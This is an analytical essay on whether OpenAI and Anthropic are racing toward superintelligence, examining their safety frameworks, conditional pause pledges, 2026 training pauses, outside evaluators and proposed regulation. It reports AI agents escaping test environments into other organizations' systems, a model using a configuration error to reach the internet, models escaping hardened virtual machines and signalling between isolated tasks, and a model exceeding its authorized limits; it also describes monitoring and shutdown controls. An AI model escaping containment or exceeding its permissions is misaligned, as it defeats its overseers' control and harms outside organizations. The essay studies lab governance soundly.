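OpenAI also cut the time for testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers had only days to look for dangerous abilities in its newest models. They had six months to test GPT-4, and one tester said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. It also said that month that it was improving its models more often and needed tests that could keep up, alongside slower checks by experts. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

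Commercial competition could explain all of this even if there were no decisive prize. Leike blamed the priority given to products, and a lab that wanted only superintelligence would have had little reason to rush out another chat model.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for dangerous models, has taken careless competitors into account since April 2025. It has two danger levels. A model with High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development as well.

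If another lab releases a High or Critical model "without instituting comparable safeguards", OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first "rigorously confirm" what has happened. It can then lower them only if:

- it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- it announces the change publicly
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to prove it.

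Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. The conditions are fairly strict, but they become easier to meet the worse a rival behaves. If a rival has already publicly released an unguarded model that can help build a weapon, a second such model adds little danger, and almost any safeguard is more protective than none.

Anthropic had made a firmer promise. Its original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outran the company's safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, does not include this requirement.

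Anthropic said it made the change because the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic could be forced to take costly precautions or pause if it found that a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had an incentive not to make such findings.

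The new policy contains three promises about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can "make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained" | It will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it can |
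| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost" | It will make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay" |

The table leaves out the situation that worried Anthropic most, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. Its promise to pause when it is ahead will also be hard to trigger, because leading labs are seldom more than a few months apart and Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody was about to catch up. The promise would lapse once a rival came close.

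Anthropic asks more of the industry than it promises to do itself. It recommends that any developer whose AI can automate research should be able to protect its models even from attackers backed by powerful states. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, full records of its AI development and outside review, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

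*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an EA Forum post by one of the people who pushed for the change, says that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post acknowledges that readers could easily have gotten a different impression, and that Anthropic was responsible for it. A commenter on the LessWrong version called the change massive, arguing that the old text clearly presented the promise as unconditional.

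In April Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other situations too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The policy also defines AI as highly capable if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. Anthropic would not count it as a doubling if AI only kept progress at its old pace, even if progress would have slowed to half that pace without AI.

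### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, graded eight companies on safety in December 2025. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, a D or lower. No company got better than a D for preparing for extinction-level risks. The grades came before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and before either lab's pauses in 2026.

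SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' risk management. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and xAI 18 percent, and rated all three weak. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, an unsigned web guide, reports that SaferAI cut its score for Anthropic's policy from 2.2 to 1.9 because of the February 2026 version. SaferAI had announced the same cut in October 2024, after an earlier revision, so the guide is probably applying an old score to the new version.

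### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organizations' computer systems. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

| Lab | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research and products |
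| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Model releases |
| Anthropic, winter | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller experiments and sales |

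In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Models often have tools and can run code during this stage of training, which makes it a likely place for an agent to break out. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what else could resume. The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

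On 7 August OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, because the model might have reached the Critical level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing work on its own model over such abilities. On 18 August The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that many Astra and cyber research jobs were still waiting. Fortune (2026) noted that work on customer products continued.

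OpenAI held back a large run that it said was for future versions of Astra, then restarted it on 28 August under new security requirements. It began releasing Astra itself on 3 September. If OpenAI were racing for a decisive prize, one would expect it to protect its research at the expense of its products, the opposite of what it did. But the danger came mainly from research systems, where models may not yet have finished their safety training, so the decision to hold back the run may reflect where OpenAI's controls had failed more than its priorities.

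OpenAI also accepted a continuing increase in the computing power its training runs need, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts at roughly 20 percent. The increase comes from a new monitoring system that checks every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI now requires the system for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

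The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October. OpenAI did not describe its new arrangements until 23 October.

OpenAI now trains these models in systems with no internet connection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI has also built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила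 систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop until it works again.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. A lab that shelves a release loses sales, but its research slows much less than in a training pause, because it can keep using the model internally. A lab racing to reach superintelligence first might want to keep its best model private anyway. The September training pause is therefore better evidence against a pure race than the shelved release.

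### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. Amodei announced the company's largest delay on 30 November, in a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

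In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic paused pretraining because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He wrote that no incident had prompted the pause. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

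The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points every six weeks. When OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day in February, OpenAI led by 1.2 points. A lab delayed by six weeks could therefore lose first place, although UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller experiments, which would make up some of the lost time.

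Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It has fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. It must now wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on more capable models, though safety research is exempt. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay.

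Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. It also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before it listed its shares.

The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in October in its prospectus, where a false statement could get it sued. It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, because the company has been short of chips and can use a cluster that is not yet training the next Claude to serve customers or run smaller experiments. Outsiders also can't tell whether the security work or the chips would have been ready in November.

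Anthropic's written policy did not require it to wait. Its promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, and it had not found that any of its models had reached that level. Anthropic put off this training run without any agreement from its rivals, although Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei also wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

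### What labs spend on safety

Nobody can yet compare the labs' safety budgets, because the published figures measure different things. Anthropic's 6 percent is the share of its research computing that went to safety in one week of July 2026. OpenAI's 20 percent is the overhead of monitoring certain training runs, while its 20 percent figure from 2023 was a promise to one team. Anthropic has given the number of people it is moving to safety and security work, but that number alone isn't enough to calculate the share of its staff doing such work.

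The labs would also have to agree on what counts as safety spending. If a lab trains a coding agent not to delete a customer's files, it could call the work safety research or product development. A lab that called it safety research would report a larger safety budget than a competitor that did the same work but called it product development, even if neither spent anything on controlling superintelligence.

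OpenAI says it is devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports a shift of resources towards safety. Neither gives an amount, so it is unclear whether safety research is growing faster than the rest of OpenAI's research. Anthropic's research computing grew about fivefold in a year, so its safety researchers would have needed about five times as much computing power just to keep the same share.

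### Lawsuits, investors and reputation

An ordinary company would also have stopped work after its software broke into other people's computers, just as airlines ground aircraft after a crash. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describing a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A company facing such claims has good reason to show that it acted quickly. This explains OpenAI's pauses better than it explains Anthropic's winter delay, which by Amodei's account did not follow an incident.

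Regulation gives labs another reason to be careful. OpenAI has published a separate document showing how its practices fit a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The California law requires large developers to publish their safety rules and follow them. This gives labs a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

A planned stock market listing could make a lab more cautious, because investors dislike disasters, or less cautious, because they want new products. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. Its shares nevertheless rose by about 7 percent on the morning after Amodei's second essay became news. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise suggests at most that the six-week delay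 did not frighten investors.

A reputation for caution helps a lab hire. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them to join. After a few did so, he says, the other companies became much more interested in the practice. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz thinks the approach is useful but that Anthropic's own standard is still far too low. He also thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set the example, and that its racing pushes others to race too.

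These motives could explain most of what both labs did, even if neither feared extinction. But a lab that expected to control the world within a year or two would care much less about its share price or a lawsuit in California. So the pauses count against the idea that either lab was racing for control it thought was within reach.

The labs' actions so far do not show what a lab would do closer to superintelligence, when a delay would set it back further. If AI ability doubles every four months, a lab that loses six weeks ends up with about four-fifths of the ability it would otherwise have had. If ability doubles every month, it ends up with less than two-fifths. A lab might accept the smaller loss in 2026 and refuse the larger one later. A racing lab might also pause to keep control of its own agents, since winning would do it little good if its AI escaped.

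### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

After Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised the same for OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organizations, ITPro reports:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
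- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

Depending on the job, evaluators can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers. This access could help them find problems that a test of the finished product would miss, but it could also expose a lab's progress on unreleased models to rivals. Evaluators still can't make a lab stop unless a contract or law gives them that power.

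OpenAI connected these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board safety committee. The Accord has no legal force and does not limit how fast they may develop AI.

### Slowing down together

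In his November essay, Amodei argued that only a law could make every lab comply. His proposals included requiring labs to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models, and a regulator could ban a dangerous release.

He also wants Congress to extend the 14-day wait to between 60 and 90 days and apply it to every frontier lab. If a lab needs 60 days to train a model and then immediately uses it to help build the next one, it could train about six generations in a year. A 14-day wait between generations would reduce that to about five, and a 90-day wait to fewer than three. The lab's people and older models could work on the next generation during the wait, so the rule would mainly slow research that depends on the newest AI, and a self-reinforcing lead depends on that research.

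Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different plan a few hours later. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and the limits would rise as developers showed that their safeguards worked. They want to test first whether people can still monitor the model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one common measure of progress. They did not specify where the limits should be. OpenAI also said that its own pauses had made it lose ground to competitors, which is the reason labs usually give for wanting a rule that binds everyone.

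Critics see such rules as a cartel. If Congress made the rules, the labs would not need the antitrust exemptions that Amodei requested in September, because American companies may lobby together even for rules that limit competition, but this does not answer the complaint that large labs would benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a small AI video company, argues in remarks reported by Freedom Bunker that rules written for labs with large legal teams would let those labs draft the terms and shut others out. He also thinks Amodei gives no thought to who would keep the regulator honest.

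The waiting period is less useful to a cartel than a freeze on training. It applies to new models that advance the frontier, so it holds back the leaders most and gives followers time to catch up. Licensing and compulsory audits would do more to keep out new competitors, because small companies would find them harder to afford. Congress could reduce that problem by applying them only to the most capable models, but a newcomer would still face them once it reached the frontier.

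A cartel also needs its main members to take part, and Google has not slowed down. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these ranks first on a list of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google may have better security than its rivals, or it may be using the weeks they have given up.

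An American law would not bind Chinese labs, and Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of theirs. If each 90-day wait set American labs back 45 days, a six-month lead would be gone after four generations of models.
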